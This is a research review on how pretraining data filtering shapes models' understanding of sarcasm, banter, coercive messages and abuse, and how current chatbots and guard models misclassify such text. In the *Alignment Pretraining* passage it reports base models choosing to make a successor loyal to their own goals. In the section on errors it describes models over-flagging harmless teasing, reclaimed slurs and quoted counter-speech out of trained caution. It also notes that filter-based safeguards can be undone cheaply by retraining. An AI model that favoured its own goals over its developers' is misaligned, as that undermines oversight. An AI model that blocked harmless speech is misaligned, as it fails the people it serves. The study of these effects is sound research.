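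Hiding words also removed medical ability more effectively than deleting whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical words hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were deleted instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Hiding words also did less damage to ability in biology, a neighboring subject, for the same loss of medical ability.

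Filtered models could still learn to recognize the subject removed from their training data, as the probes described earlier showed. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models in predicting medical text but came closer to them in recognizing it. A developer who checked only how well a filtered model predicts rude text could therefore misjudge how well it recognizes rudeness.

The finding doesn't carry over easily to tone. A filtered model can spot medical words because they are unfamiliar, but most words in an insult are familiar.

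A filter that hid hostile uses of "bastard" and kept friendly ones would also be hard to build in practice, because it would need to judge each use from its context, which is the skill the finished model is supposed to learn. Rathi and Radford needed context to filter medical words, since "virus" is medical on a page about people but not on one about computers, so they built a classifier that reads the text on both sides of each word. A simpler filter that hid every use of "bastard" would avoid the problem, but it would hide the friendly uses too.

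### Adding good examples

*Alignment Pretraining* compared deleting bad examples with adding good ones. It examined how AI systems behave, not how people talk, but the side-by-side comparison is still useful.

The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them dilemmas with two options, one of them harmful. In one dilemma, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to the system's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful option. The added documents described AI systems behaving well in situations similar to those in the first set of questions, but none matched the second set.

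| Pretraining data | First set (%) | Second set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 |

The filter flagged about 9% of the main corpus, and the researchers replaced those documents with repeats of the remaining ones to keep the total the same. The good examples made up only about 1% of the training text but had a much larger effect than the filter. Combining the two worked about as well as using the good examples alone.

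Deletion did help, though, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that filtering works on knowledge but not on tendencies. In the experiments on toxic output, filtered base models also reliably wrote less abuse, so filters clearly can weaken a tendency in a base model. Maini and colleagues were testing whether the improvement survives later training and deliberate attacks, which remains doubtful.

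The effect of the good examples persisted after ordinary post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat their runs, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real task.

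The equivalent for tone would be text in which people interpret each other's remarks. An advice column might discuss whether a boss who says "only joking" really is. A novel might report an insult and then show the other person laughing. Such passages contain the rude words along with evidence of how someone meant them, much as the good examples pair a bad option with a reason to reject it. They might teach a model more about intent than the same quantity of raw forum posts, but this is a guess, because the experiment measured what models choose, which can improve without any improvement in what they recognize.

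### When to add the safety text

Sam, Goyal and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *Safety Pretraining*, studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues, with or without tagged unsafe text, at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Before any of this material was introduced, the models were trained on safe text only.

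When the base models generated text in the usual way, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe, and those that started receiving the extra material 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% gave the best result. Starting at the beginning of training was best only with the search procedure that uses the tags.

These results support adding material to a safe corpus, but they don't confirm that safe text is worse than raw text, because none of the models compared were trained on raw data. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the models that started earlier also saw more of the added text, but they argue that the amount can't be the whole explanation, since the models that saw the most were not always the safest.

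In one part of the study relevant to recognition, the researchers trained probes on each model's activations to separate safe web pages from unsafe ones. The probes did better when the extra material was added earlier in training. The effect was slight when that material was only rewritten pages and refusals, and clearer when the corpus also contained tagged unsafe text.

This is encouraging for tagging, but the test favors it. The tags marked pages that an automated safety scale had rated unsafe, and the probes had to predict ratings from the same scale. The tagged models may have learned a general sense of what is harmful, or only what this scale counts as unsafe. Because sarcasm, slang and slurs all add points on the scale, a model could predict its ratings well without being able to tell a joke from an attack. Tags that distinguished between friendly, quoted and hostile insults would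 allow a better test, though someone would have to produce reliable labels.

The evidence on timing is inconsistent. In *Alignment Pretraining*, good examples added only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and Lu and colleagues' safety text helped only at the very end. Sam and colleagues, however, got their most durable refusals by starting much earlier. The studies used different texts and measured different behavior, so they don't support a general rule about timing, and none tested when a model best learns about tone.

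### Restoring what a filter removed

If filtering damages a model's grasp of tone, a developer may be able to repair it later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, released by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, measured what such a repair takes for models pretrained without viral proteins. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and all, filtered or not, were trained on about 315 billion tokens.

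Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost ability. For the largest model, the most expensive repair cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. The full course of extra training used about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the pretraining total, and made the model slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

The same researchers estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, so its safeguard is durable only compared with the alternatives. Both groups point out that an attacker would also need suitable data. *Deep Ignorance* took its biology material from WMDP, a larger collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and its researchers suspect that truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

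Data is much less of an obstacle for a developer who wants to restore a model's understanding of rude language. The developer already has the pages that the filter removed, and anyone else can find forum arguments on the open web. HateBERT shows that extra training on such text can improve the recognition of abuse, at least in a model previously trained on very little of it. But the retrained model might also write more abuse, and the developer would then have to train that tendency away.

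The protein study also suggests that experiments on small models may understate the damage. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much. Most of the damage was to predictions for retroviruses, the family that unfiltered models had learned best.

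A filter can only take away an ability that a model would otherwise have gained. A model with one or two billion parameters may be so poor at sarcasm that filtering makes little difference, while a much larger one could have learned a good deal from the deleted pages. But the larger model might instead learn enough from the few examples that the filter misses. The protein results favor the first possibility and Rathi and Radford's medical probes favor the second, though neither study involved rude language.

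## Sarcasm, manipulation and changes of tone

Apparently no one has published an experiment that removes offensive text from a pretraining corpus and then tests whether the model still understands sarcasm, manipulation or changes of tone. Longpre and colleagues came closest with their 28-model experiment, which tested abuse detection, toxic output and question answering. The remaining evidence is indirect. Some researchers have compared models trained on tweets with models trained on edited prose, and others have trained models on one register at a time. Sarcasm scores are also available for recent chatbots, but most of their developers disclose little about what they filtered.

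### Friendly words and hostile words

Sarcasm usually puts friendly words to an unfriendly use. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, turn this idea into a rule. They score the literal meaning of a remark, M, from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). On the same scale they score E, how people would normally feel about the situation. A remark counts as sarcastic if the two have different signs:

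sgn(M) ≠ sgn(E)

Scores within 0.05 of zero count as neutral. Suppose a cyclist gets a second flat tire in an hour and says, "Wonderful, just what I needed." The words might score 0.9 and the situation −0.7, so the rule correctly labels the remark sarcastic.

The rule also flags some remarks that are not sarcastic. For example, a friend might say "You absolute bastard" to a rider who has just won a race. The words could score −0.8 and the situation 0.8, but the friend means it warmly. Inoshita and Mizuno's full system also estimates the speaker's intention, which should help with such cases.

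An affectionate insult uses hostile words for a friendly purpose, which makes it nearly the reverse of sarcasm. A word list would remove a page containing the friend's insult but keep one containing the cyclist's sarcastic remark. If models learn tone mainly from examples, word lists should harm their understanding of banter more than their understanding of sarcasm, and a sarcasm test would miss most of that harm.

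Sarcasm can also be vulgar, but the tests contain little vulgar sarcasm. *KoCoSa* (2024), which presents a Korean dataset, notes that sarcastic remarks are sometimes offensive. Yet screening 17,073 dialogues with OpenAI's moderation tool and a list of swear words removed only 28, about one in 600. A language model wrote the dialogues, so people's sarcasm is probably ruder.

A filter aimed at tone could remove much more sarcasm than a word list does. Maini and colleagues used a safety scale that gives a page points for sarcastic remarks, so their corpus of pages scoring 0 probably contains much less sarcasm than the unfiltered data. They tested the resulting model on harmful requests and general knowledge, so its grasp of sarcasm is unknown.

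### How researchers label sarcasm

On Reddit, people sometimes end a sarcastic comment with "/s" so that nobody takes it at face value. The Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus (SARC) uses this mark as its label, so researchers don't have to judge each comment. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) describes SARC as a collection of 533 million comments, 1.3 million of them marked.

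"A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm" reports that 2% of the comments in its corpus are sarcastic but lack the "/s" that marks sarcasm. That would be more than ten million comments, about eight times the number with the mark. The paper puts the opposite error, a "/s" on a sincere comment, at 1%. This must mean 1% of the marked comments, because 1% of the whole corpus would be more than all the marked comments combined.

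The marked comments are therefore a small and probably unusual part of Reddit's sarcasm. People are most likely to add "/s" when they expect strangers to misread them. Friends who tease each other in a small cycling forum would rarely need it, so a corpus labelled this way probably contains little of their sarcasm.

Twitter users have similarly used hashtags to mark irony. According to *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (2022), the most widely used irony dataset contains 4,792 tweets, half of them ironic, which researchers found by searching for tags including #irony, #sarcasm and #not. *NIHRIO at SemEval-2018 Task 3* (2018), which describes an entry in the competition built on this dataset, gives the example "It is awesome to go to bed at 3 am #not". Systems in the competition also had to distinguish irony that reverses a literal meaning from other verbal irony and from situational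 irony, in which events contradict expectations.

Other datasets use readers' judgments of a remark, which may differ from what the writer meant. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) tested whether detectors fine-tuned on one dataset worked on others with different kinds of labels and conversations. Most did not transfer well. A high score on one sarcasm test is therefore weak evidence that a model understands sarcasm in general.

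### Models trained on tweets

Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) trained BERTweet on 850 million English tweets. It has the same architecture as the smaller version of BERT and uses the training procedure of RoBERTa, which was trained on books, Wikipedia, news and other web pages. Comparing BERTweet with RoBERTa is a rough test of what a model gains from training on informal text.

Hugging Face's *Irony detection in English* documents an irony classifier built on BERTweet and gives macro F1 scores for several fine-tuned models on four tests, all consisting of tweets. RoBERTuito is a similar model trained mainly on Spanish tweets.

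| Model | Main training text | Sentiment | Emotion | Hate speech | Irony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 69.6 | 42.7 | 56.0 | 68.1 |
| RoBERTa | Books, Wikipedia, news, web pages | 70.4 | 45.0 | 55.1 | 70.4 |
| RoBERTuito | Spanish tweets | 69.6 | 43.0 | 57.5 | 73.9 |
| BERTweet | English tweets | 72.0 | 43.1 | 57.7 | 80.8 |

BERTweet scored 10.4 points higher than RoBERTa on irony detection, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. It scored only 2.6 points higher on hate speech detection and slightly lower on emotion classification. If BERTweet's advantage came only from exposure to how people write on Twitter, its gains should have been more even across these tasks.

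One explanation is that irony depends on register more than the other tasks do. *TweetEval* (2020), a collection of seven tweet classification tasks, includes the ironic example "Leaving whilst its dark is fun". The words are all common, so recognizing the irony requires familiarity with the flat, cheerful way people complain about their working hours. Someone who had read only encyclopedias and news reports might well take the tweet literally.

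BERTweet may have done well on the irony test because of the hashtags in its training data. It learned by predicting hidden words in tweets. When the hidden word was "#not" or "#sarcasm", the model had to use the rest of the tweet to determine whether the writer was being ironic, which is almost exactly the task in the irony test. Its training may therefore have included many examples of that task, along with the correct answers.

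BERTweet's training data could easily have included the test tweets from the 2018 irony competition, with their hashtags still attached. *Not-NUTs at W-NUT 2020 Task 2* (2020), which describes a system built on BERTweet, says that nearly all of the model's training tweets date from January 2012 to August 2019. Training a second BERTweet without any tweets that carried these hashtags would show how much the hashtags helped.

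RoBERTuito, which was trained mainly on Spanish tweets, scored 3.5 points higher than RoBERTa on English irony. RoBERTa's score varied by about three points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, some of BERTweet's advantage probably comes from features that tweets share across languages, such as emoji and hashtags.

The larger problem is that the comparison doesn't isolate offensive language. BERTweet's tweets differ from RoBERTa's training text in length, subject, spelling and platform as well as in rudeness. It was similarly unclear whether HateBERT's gains came from abusive text or from ordinary social media text. For irony, the most useful experiment would be to train one model on all the tweets and another on the same number of tweets, with harmless tweets replacing the offensive ones. If the second model did equally well, removing vulgar text would be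 fairly safe for irony as long as the casual text stayed in.

### Reddit sarcasm

Researchers have given many later models a test based on SARC. Gole and Miranskyy used SARC comments from a politics forum, half of them marked as sarcastic, and gave each model the preceding comments as well as the reply. The table combines their results with earlier ones that they cite.

| Detector | Accuracy (%) |
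|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B chat, asked directly | 51 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), asked directly | 70 |
| Simple classifier using pairs of adjacent words | 77 |
| GPT-3 175B, fine-tuned | 81 |
| Average human reader | 83 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 83.5 |
| Majority vote of five human readers | 85 |

The word-pair classifier beat GPT-4 by seven points, presumably without understanding the conversation. Sarcastic replies about politics must therefore use some recognizable phrases, perhaps openings such as "yeah, because". Fine-tuned models can learn these phrases too, so Llama 2's score of 83.5% does not mean that it understands sarcasm as well as a person does.

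Llama 2's two scores are relevant to filtering because Meta deliberately left toxic text in the model's pretraining corpus. When asked directly, the chat version scored close to chance. Its F1 was 0.67, which a model would get by calling every comment sarcastic. After fine-tuning on about ten thousand labelled comments, the base version matched the average human reader. Exposure to unfiltered text was evidently not enough to make the chat version a useful detector without labels, but the base version may have needed that exposure to learn so much from them. Testing this would require giving a filtered Llama 2 the same fine-tuning.

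*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult reasoning tests, includes a task based on SARC. Each question contains three separate replies, and a model gets credit only if it classifies all three correctly, so random guessing scores 12.5%. GPT-4o scored 38.5% and o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored 24.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 37.5%, compared with 86.0% on the task this one replaced.

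Much of that fall comes from the scoring. If a model's chance of being right is the same for each reply and its errors are independent, its score is that chance cubed. Gemini's 37.5% corresponds to about 72% accuracy on single replies, and GPT-4o's score to about 73%, close to what GPT-4 achieved on the politics comments. The average human reader of those comments, who was 83% accurate, would score 57% under this rule. The older task was also easier because it involved picking the sarcastic one of two nearly identical statements and excluded examples that required specialized knowledge.

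These are early 2025 models, and newer ones have done much better on the benchmark as a whole. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a public ranking, lists Google's Gemma 4 31B at 74.4%, compared with 44.8% for the best model in the original results. That score combines 23 tasks, so the improvement on sarcasm could be larger or smaller.

o3-mini's low score suggests that longer reasoning does not automatically help. *The Register Gap* (2026), a study of Nigerian public discourse, describes an earlier benchmark on which prompting models to reason step by step could make their sarcasm detection worse. It attributes this to sarcasm being something readers grasp as a whole. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, similarly cite a study in which GPT-4 performed at roughly human level on sentiment and political stance but still had trouble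 with sarcasm.

### Near-perfect scores on polite sarcasm

More recent results are much higher, at least for one kind of sarcasm. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 inexpensive models in September 2025 on invented social media posts about academic research. The models had to distinguish sarcastic criticism from sincere criticism, sincere praise, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure.

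In one sarcastic post, the writer claims to be "deeply impressed" by a study in which two minutes of mindfulness raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100, and ends by praising the study as a model of how "marginal gains, carefully celebrated" can change policy. To recognize the sarcasm, a reader has to notice that 0.8 points is a tiny improvement and that nobody would sincerely be this pleased about it. Only 11 of the 59 models identified the post as sarcastic, and the rest classified it as genuine praise.

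On the main set of 500 posts, the models caught an average of 52% of the sarcastic ones, compared with at least 93% for every other category. The best models did far better. On a harder set of 500 posts, all sarcastic, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 100% and GPT-5 Mini 99%. A model could get a perfect score on the harder set by calling everything sarcastic, but these two were also almost perfect on the main set. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, caught only 4%.

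Some developers of the high-scoring models are known to have filtered their training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier found in their survey that the Qwen team used toxicity classifiers on pretraining text, and Qwen3 235B caught 99.8% of the harder posts. The survey may not describe this model's training data, and there is no unfiltered version of the model for comparison. Still, the score makes it unlikely that toxicity filtering prevents a large model from learning to recognize polite sarcasm.

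Model size seems to matter much more than filtering. Llama 4 Maverick, a far larger model from the same company as Llama 3.2 3B, caught all of the harder posts. The 96-point gap between the two models is much larger than any effect of filtering on abuse detection in the earlier experiments, although they also differ in many other ways, including their training data.

Haman's test has two important limits. First, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post was kept only if both models and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on its label. Haman then checked the labels. This screening removed the ambiguous cases that cause people the most trouble, and it may favor Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, which belong to the same model families as two of the labelers. Second, the posts are polite prose about effect sizes and sample sizes, which a toxicity filter would almost never remove.

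*Small Wins Big* (Majumder and Sen, 2026) reports much lower scores for four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. They classified English news headlines as sarcastic or not sarcastic with 61% to 69% accuracy. The headlines came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and HuffPost, a conventional news site, and every Onion headline was labelled sarcastic. The scores are low partly because of these labels, since a satirical headline can be absurd without being sarcastic, and a model that applied the dictionary definition would be marked wrong.

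Their second comparison is more informative because it used the same headlines and labels. When Majumder and Sen used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate the headlines into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, the models' accuracy fell by 7 to 17 percentage points. Some of the fall is due to bad translations, since human checkers found about 15% of a sample unsatisfactory. The rest suggests that models are worse at recognizing the same joke in a less familiar variety of language. A small model trained on English headlines and then fine-tuned on a small amount of Hinglish reached 84%, so a modest number of labelled examples again helped considerably.

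Sarcasm tests may also leave out the roughest examples. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) used keywords to remove claims about subjects such as firearms, suicide and the Holocaust from a sarcasm dataset, so that the models' safety training would not affect their answers. This is a sensible way to separate a model's ability to recognize sarcasm from its refusal to answer, but a score from the cleaned dataset doesn't measure how well the model recognizes sarcasm about the Holocaust, which a forum moderator has to do.

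### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues come closest to testing how the register of pretraining text affects a model, because they trained models on single registers. They started with a large deduplicated web corpus and chose it over a more thoroughly cleaned version because cleaning might affect some registers more than others. An automatic classifier had labelled each document by register, and a document could have several labels. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens, repeating text where a register had less.

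The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks.

| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| How-to instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Forum discussion | 43.1 |
| Speeches and interviews | 42.2 |
| News | 41.8 |
| Advertising and sales pages | 39.3 |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8 |
| All registers together | 45.7 |

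The forum model scored only 2.6 points below the model trained on everything and did better than the news model, even though quality filters tend to discard forum text. The best mixture combined instructions, descriptions and opinion, and scored 47.5%. Adding narrative lowered the score to 47.2%, and adding forum discussion as well lowered it to 46.4%. Each addition left less room for the other registers because the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so the forum text may have lowered the score only by replacing text that was more useful for these benchmarks.

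None of the nine benchmarks tests recognition of register or tone. The closest is Social IQa, which contains questions about people's feelings and motives in everyday situations. Models trained on narrative and opinion did best on it, which fits the idea that models learn how people react to each other from stories and reviews. But no model improved by more than about three percentage points during training, so the test barely distinguishes a model that has learned something from one that has not.

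The researchers warn that their choice of benchmarks disadvantages some registers, such as lyrics. The same applies to forum discussion. An argument about bicycle lanes is unlikely to teach a model much school science, but it might teach the model to tell when a polite disagreement has turned nasty.

The missing test would take little work because the trained models already exist. Researchers could train probes on each model's activations to distinguish friendly teasing from hostile exchanges, then compare the forum model with the others. They could also score the forum text for toxicity and train two new models, one on all of it and one on only the less toxic part. This would separate the effect of losing a register from the effect of losing only its offensive language, which no study of pretraining by register has done.

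Some tests cover small changes of tone. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* also uses a sentiment dataset of film reviews, and its preprocessing keeps fragments where a few added words turn a favorable judgment unfavorable. However, the change is easy to detect when "but" follows a compliment, and film reviews rarely depend on the relationship between two people.

A change of register can also convey meaning by itself. According to *The Register Gap*, Nigerian speakers often signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English into Pidgin, and the usual benchmarks do not capture this. Someone who accurately repeats a minister's promise in Pidgin may still be mocking it. To learn this, a model needs documents that contain both varieties. A filter that discards pages because their English looks irregular would remove many of these documents, even if they contained no swearing.

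### A polite but coercive message

Manipulation raises a different problem, because its wording can be considerate throughout. Suppose a man sends his partner this message:

"Have a lovely evening with your sister, you deserve it. I'll be fine on my own, I'm used to it. You got so confused last time that I've put your bank card somewhere safe. Home by nine, yes? x"

Each sentence could come from a kind person, but over the whole message he makes his partner feel guilty for going out, casts doubt on her memory, takes away her money and sets a curfew. Most importantly, he has taken the card, which he presents as a favor. A reader who notices only the tone would probably find the message affectionate.

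A word-list filter would leave this message in a corpus because the message contains no listed word. A toxicity classifier would probably leave it in too. The classifiers used to filter the open corpus Dolma detect only hate and "NSFW" material, according to Arnett and colleagues, and the message is neither. A broader filter for harmful content might remove the message if the filter's instructions covered emotional abuse or coercive control.

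The two approaches are therefore likely to leave models with different weaknesses. Text filtered with a word list should still contain plenty of polite coercion, but little friendly swearing. A broad and accurate harm filter might leave many friendly insults in the text, if it recognized them as harmless, but hardly any messages like this one.

The effect of word lists on manipulative messages is harder to predict because filters remove whole documents. People who publish such messages have usually received them and post them on advice forums to ask whether they are overreacting. Someone might reply, "He's taken your bank card. The bastard wants you stuck at home." This reply is the most useful part of the page for a model because it explains what the sender is trying to do. A filter that blocks "bastard" would remove the whole page, including the original message.

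A harm filter could keep a page of advice that quotes coercive messages if it distinguished between promoting harm and discussing it, as Mendu and colleagues tried to do. The model would then lose mainly the examples that come without an explanation and keep those that have one, which may be better to learn from. But GPT-4 Omni often confused promotion with discussion in their tests, and a filter that made the same mistake with coercive messages would remove the advice as well as the abuse.

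*MentalManip* (2024), one of the main datasets for this kind of language, contains 4,000 dialogues from films. Its labels record whether one character manipulates another, which techniques the character uses and which of the victim's vulnerabilities they exploit. Leading models at the time did poorly at recognizing and classifying the manipulation. Chatbots have improved a lot since, so that result is probably out of date.

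In the same paper, fine-tuning models on existing datasets about toxicity and mental health did not overcome their difficulty in detecting manipulation. This suggests that examples of insults and slurs teach a model little about manipulation, and that filtering them out should do little direct harm to its ability to detect manipulation. The evidence is limited, because a few thousand labelled comments are a poor substitute for the novels, scripts and forum threads that a filter might remove from a pretraining corpus.

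### Testing the predictions

Researchers could test this directly by pretraining four models on different versions of the same corpus. The first version would be unfiltered, the second filtered with a word list and the third filtered with a broad harm filter. The fourth would have documents removed at random, to control for the amount of text. Researchers would then test all four models on banter, sarcasm and polite manipulation. If the argument about wording is right, the word list should lower scores most on banter, and the harm filter should lower them most on manipulation.

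If small models can barely detect sarcasm, filtered and unfiltered versions will get similar scores whatever the filter removed. This is a risk because most of the filtering experiments so far used models with one or two billion parameters, and even the larger Llama 3.2 3B caught only 4% of Haman's harder sarcastic posts. Researchers could avoid the problem by using much larger models, at considerable expense, or by fine-tuning all four small models on the same labelled examples before the test. BERTweet, which has far fewer parameters than any of these models, did well on irony after fine-tuning.

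## How current chatbots and guard models detect abuse

Most of the filtering experiments used models with one or two billion parameters. Moderators can now use far larger chatbots, or guard models built to label text as safe or unsafe. If filtering leaves a lasting weakness, it might show up in these systems' mistakes. But a system can mislabel abuse for reasons unrelated to its pretraining data, so the kinds of mistakes it makes matter as much as its scores.

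### Explicit abuse

HateCheck is a public set of 3,728 short English test cases covering 29 skills, such as recognizing threats, detecting abuse despite altered spellings and telling abuse from a complaint that quotes it. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested several models on HateCheck and three other datasets, giving each model a definition of hate speech to match the dataset. The table shows macro-F1 for two OpenAI chatbots and CoPE, a guard model with nine billion parameters.

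| Dataset | Kind of text | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Constructed test cases | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.936 |
| DynaHate | Messages written to fool a classifier | 0.897 | 0.858 | 0.826 |
| HateXplain | Posts from Twitter and Gab | 0.776 | 0.677 | 0.641 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.676 |

In the 28-model experiment, strict filtering hurt performance most on DynaHate. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.897 on that dataset without being fine-tuned on it, while DistilBERT, a small model fine-tuned on DynaHate's training examples, scored 0.803. GPT-6 Sol can still recognize most of this abuse, whatever OpenAI removed from its pretraining data. However, the datasets have been public for years, and the chatbots may have trained on some of them.

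Chinese chatbots do about as well on the constructed cases. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck in September 2026. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless ones, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966.

The scores on real posts are much lower. Real posts are messier than constructed ones, and people disagree more about how to label them.

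### Implicit abuse and coded terms

Swearing still misleads many models. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues tested several language models on text in which hatefulness and profanity varied separately. The models did consistently worse on subtle hate without swearing and on harmless swearing. A model might learn to treat swearing as a sign of hate if filtering with a word list had removed most of the friendly swearing from its corpus, or equally if most of the hateful comments in its labelled examples contained swear words.

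*SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies HateCheck's approach to Southeast Asian languages. On its test cases in one language, OpenAI's o3 detected 98% of dehumanizing statements and 88% of implicit insults. Google's Gemini detected 94% and 84%, and DeepSeek detected 79% and 38%. All these cases are hateful, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%, and the gap between the two kinds of abuse is more informative than either score. That gap may also reflect how little text in the language the models were trained on.

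Comparable scores for coded terms are harder to find. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a 2026 comment from a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, gives examples but no detection rates. In one example, a video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz carries the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar.

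A word list would not remove that caption from a corpus, and a toxicity classifier might not either. Filtering could still remove the openly hostile threads that make the emoji's meaning obvious. But coded terms also change quickly, and a model can't learn a term from its pretraining corpus if people invented it after the corpus was collected. A test of whether filtering makes models miss coded terms would need to separate terms that predate the corpus from newer ones.

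### Three causes of error

A chatbot might label "Glad you're in one piece, you daft bastard" as abuse for several reasons. It may never have learned that friends talk like this, which filtering its training data could cause. It may have learned the usage but flag the remark anyway because its safety training rewarded caution. Or it may be following a policy that bans "bastard" in any context, in which case the label is correct under that policy, even if someone who prefers a different policy would call it a mistake.

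Asking a model to explain its label can help show whether it misunderstood a remark or understood it and flagged it anyway. A model that describes the remark as friendly teasing and still flags it has evidently learned the usage. Explanations are weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer, since the stated reasons often differ from the computation behind the label. Wang and Song therefore treat explanations only as a model's stated criteria.

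For example, HateCheck contains 173 cases in which someone quotes hate speech to challenge it. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the Chinese chatbots, wrongly labelled 27 of them hateful. Its explanations mentioned the quotation, and one criticized the insulting words even though it described them as "presented as a quotation". The model had recognized what the writer was doing, so the error probably comes from caution or from its interpretation of the rules.

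Older and smaller models did far worse than MiniMax, whose error rate was 16%. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) used HateCheck to test Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL, which mislabelled between 77% and 94% of the quoted counter-speech. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to any single change, but difficulty with quotation is evidently not a fixed limit of language models.

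### Reclaimed slurs

Models have more persistent trouble with reclaimed slurs. In 2024, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* reported that every model tested overwhelmingly flagged them as harmful. Melis and colleagues found that Llama 3 mislabelled 71% of HateCheck's reclaimed slurs. In Wang and Song's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 13 harmless statements about Black people, eight of which contained a reclaimed slur.

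In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran a more detailed test on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs for Black people, gay people or women. Members of the targeted groups judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming the poster belonged to the group. The researchers compared the majority vote on each post with the labels from four general models and four moderation systems, most of them released in 2024.

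Agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 for the three slurs combined, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was highest for the slur against women, while nearly every system scored below zero for the anti-Black slur. The guard model WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed uses and nearly all the derogatory ones, so it was effectively flagging the slurs regardless of how they were used.

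The human labels are unreliable, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that the models never learned the usage. The posts and labels come from an earlier study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in which 21 people completed the labelling. Their agreement with one another, on a similar scale where 0 means chance, was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the anti-Black slur. The models also agreed least with the majority label on the anti-Black slur. Even a model that identified tone perfectly would often disagree with a majority vote that was close to arbitrary.

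The annotators also had little context. A short post rarely reveals who wrote it or who was meant to read it, and the same words can be friendly from one person and hostile from another. Pretraining a model on unfiltered text would not supply that missing information.

The guard models' written policies help distinguish flags that follow the policy from flags that contradict it. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of sensitive personal characteristics. A friendly use between members of the same group does neither, so it should pass under this policy, but Llama Guard still flagged reclaimed uses of the anti-Black and anti-gay slurs at high rates. The policy for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, names racial slurs as hate speech, so ShieldGemma may be applying its policy faithfully when it flags a reclaimed slur.

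Chance and Chang then added a line to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for detecting reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labeled every post as reclaimed would score 0.74. The added line lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, so ShieldGemma may have distinguished somewhat between the two, although Chance and Chang call the shift uniform.

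### The same sentence about different groups

Wang and Song also tested whether chatbots treat the same sentence differently depending on whom it attacks. They used 421 HateCheck templates, each with a slot for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so it can't explain why a model catches an insult against six groups but misses it against the seventh.

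Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed roughly 9% of the hateful statements about women but only about 1% of the same statements about other groups. DeepSeek Flash had a gap of 4.4 percentage points. The other two chatbots had smaller gaps or none.

In its explanations, Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech against a group. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates that it got wrong for some groups, including women, but not for others.

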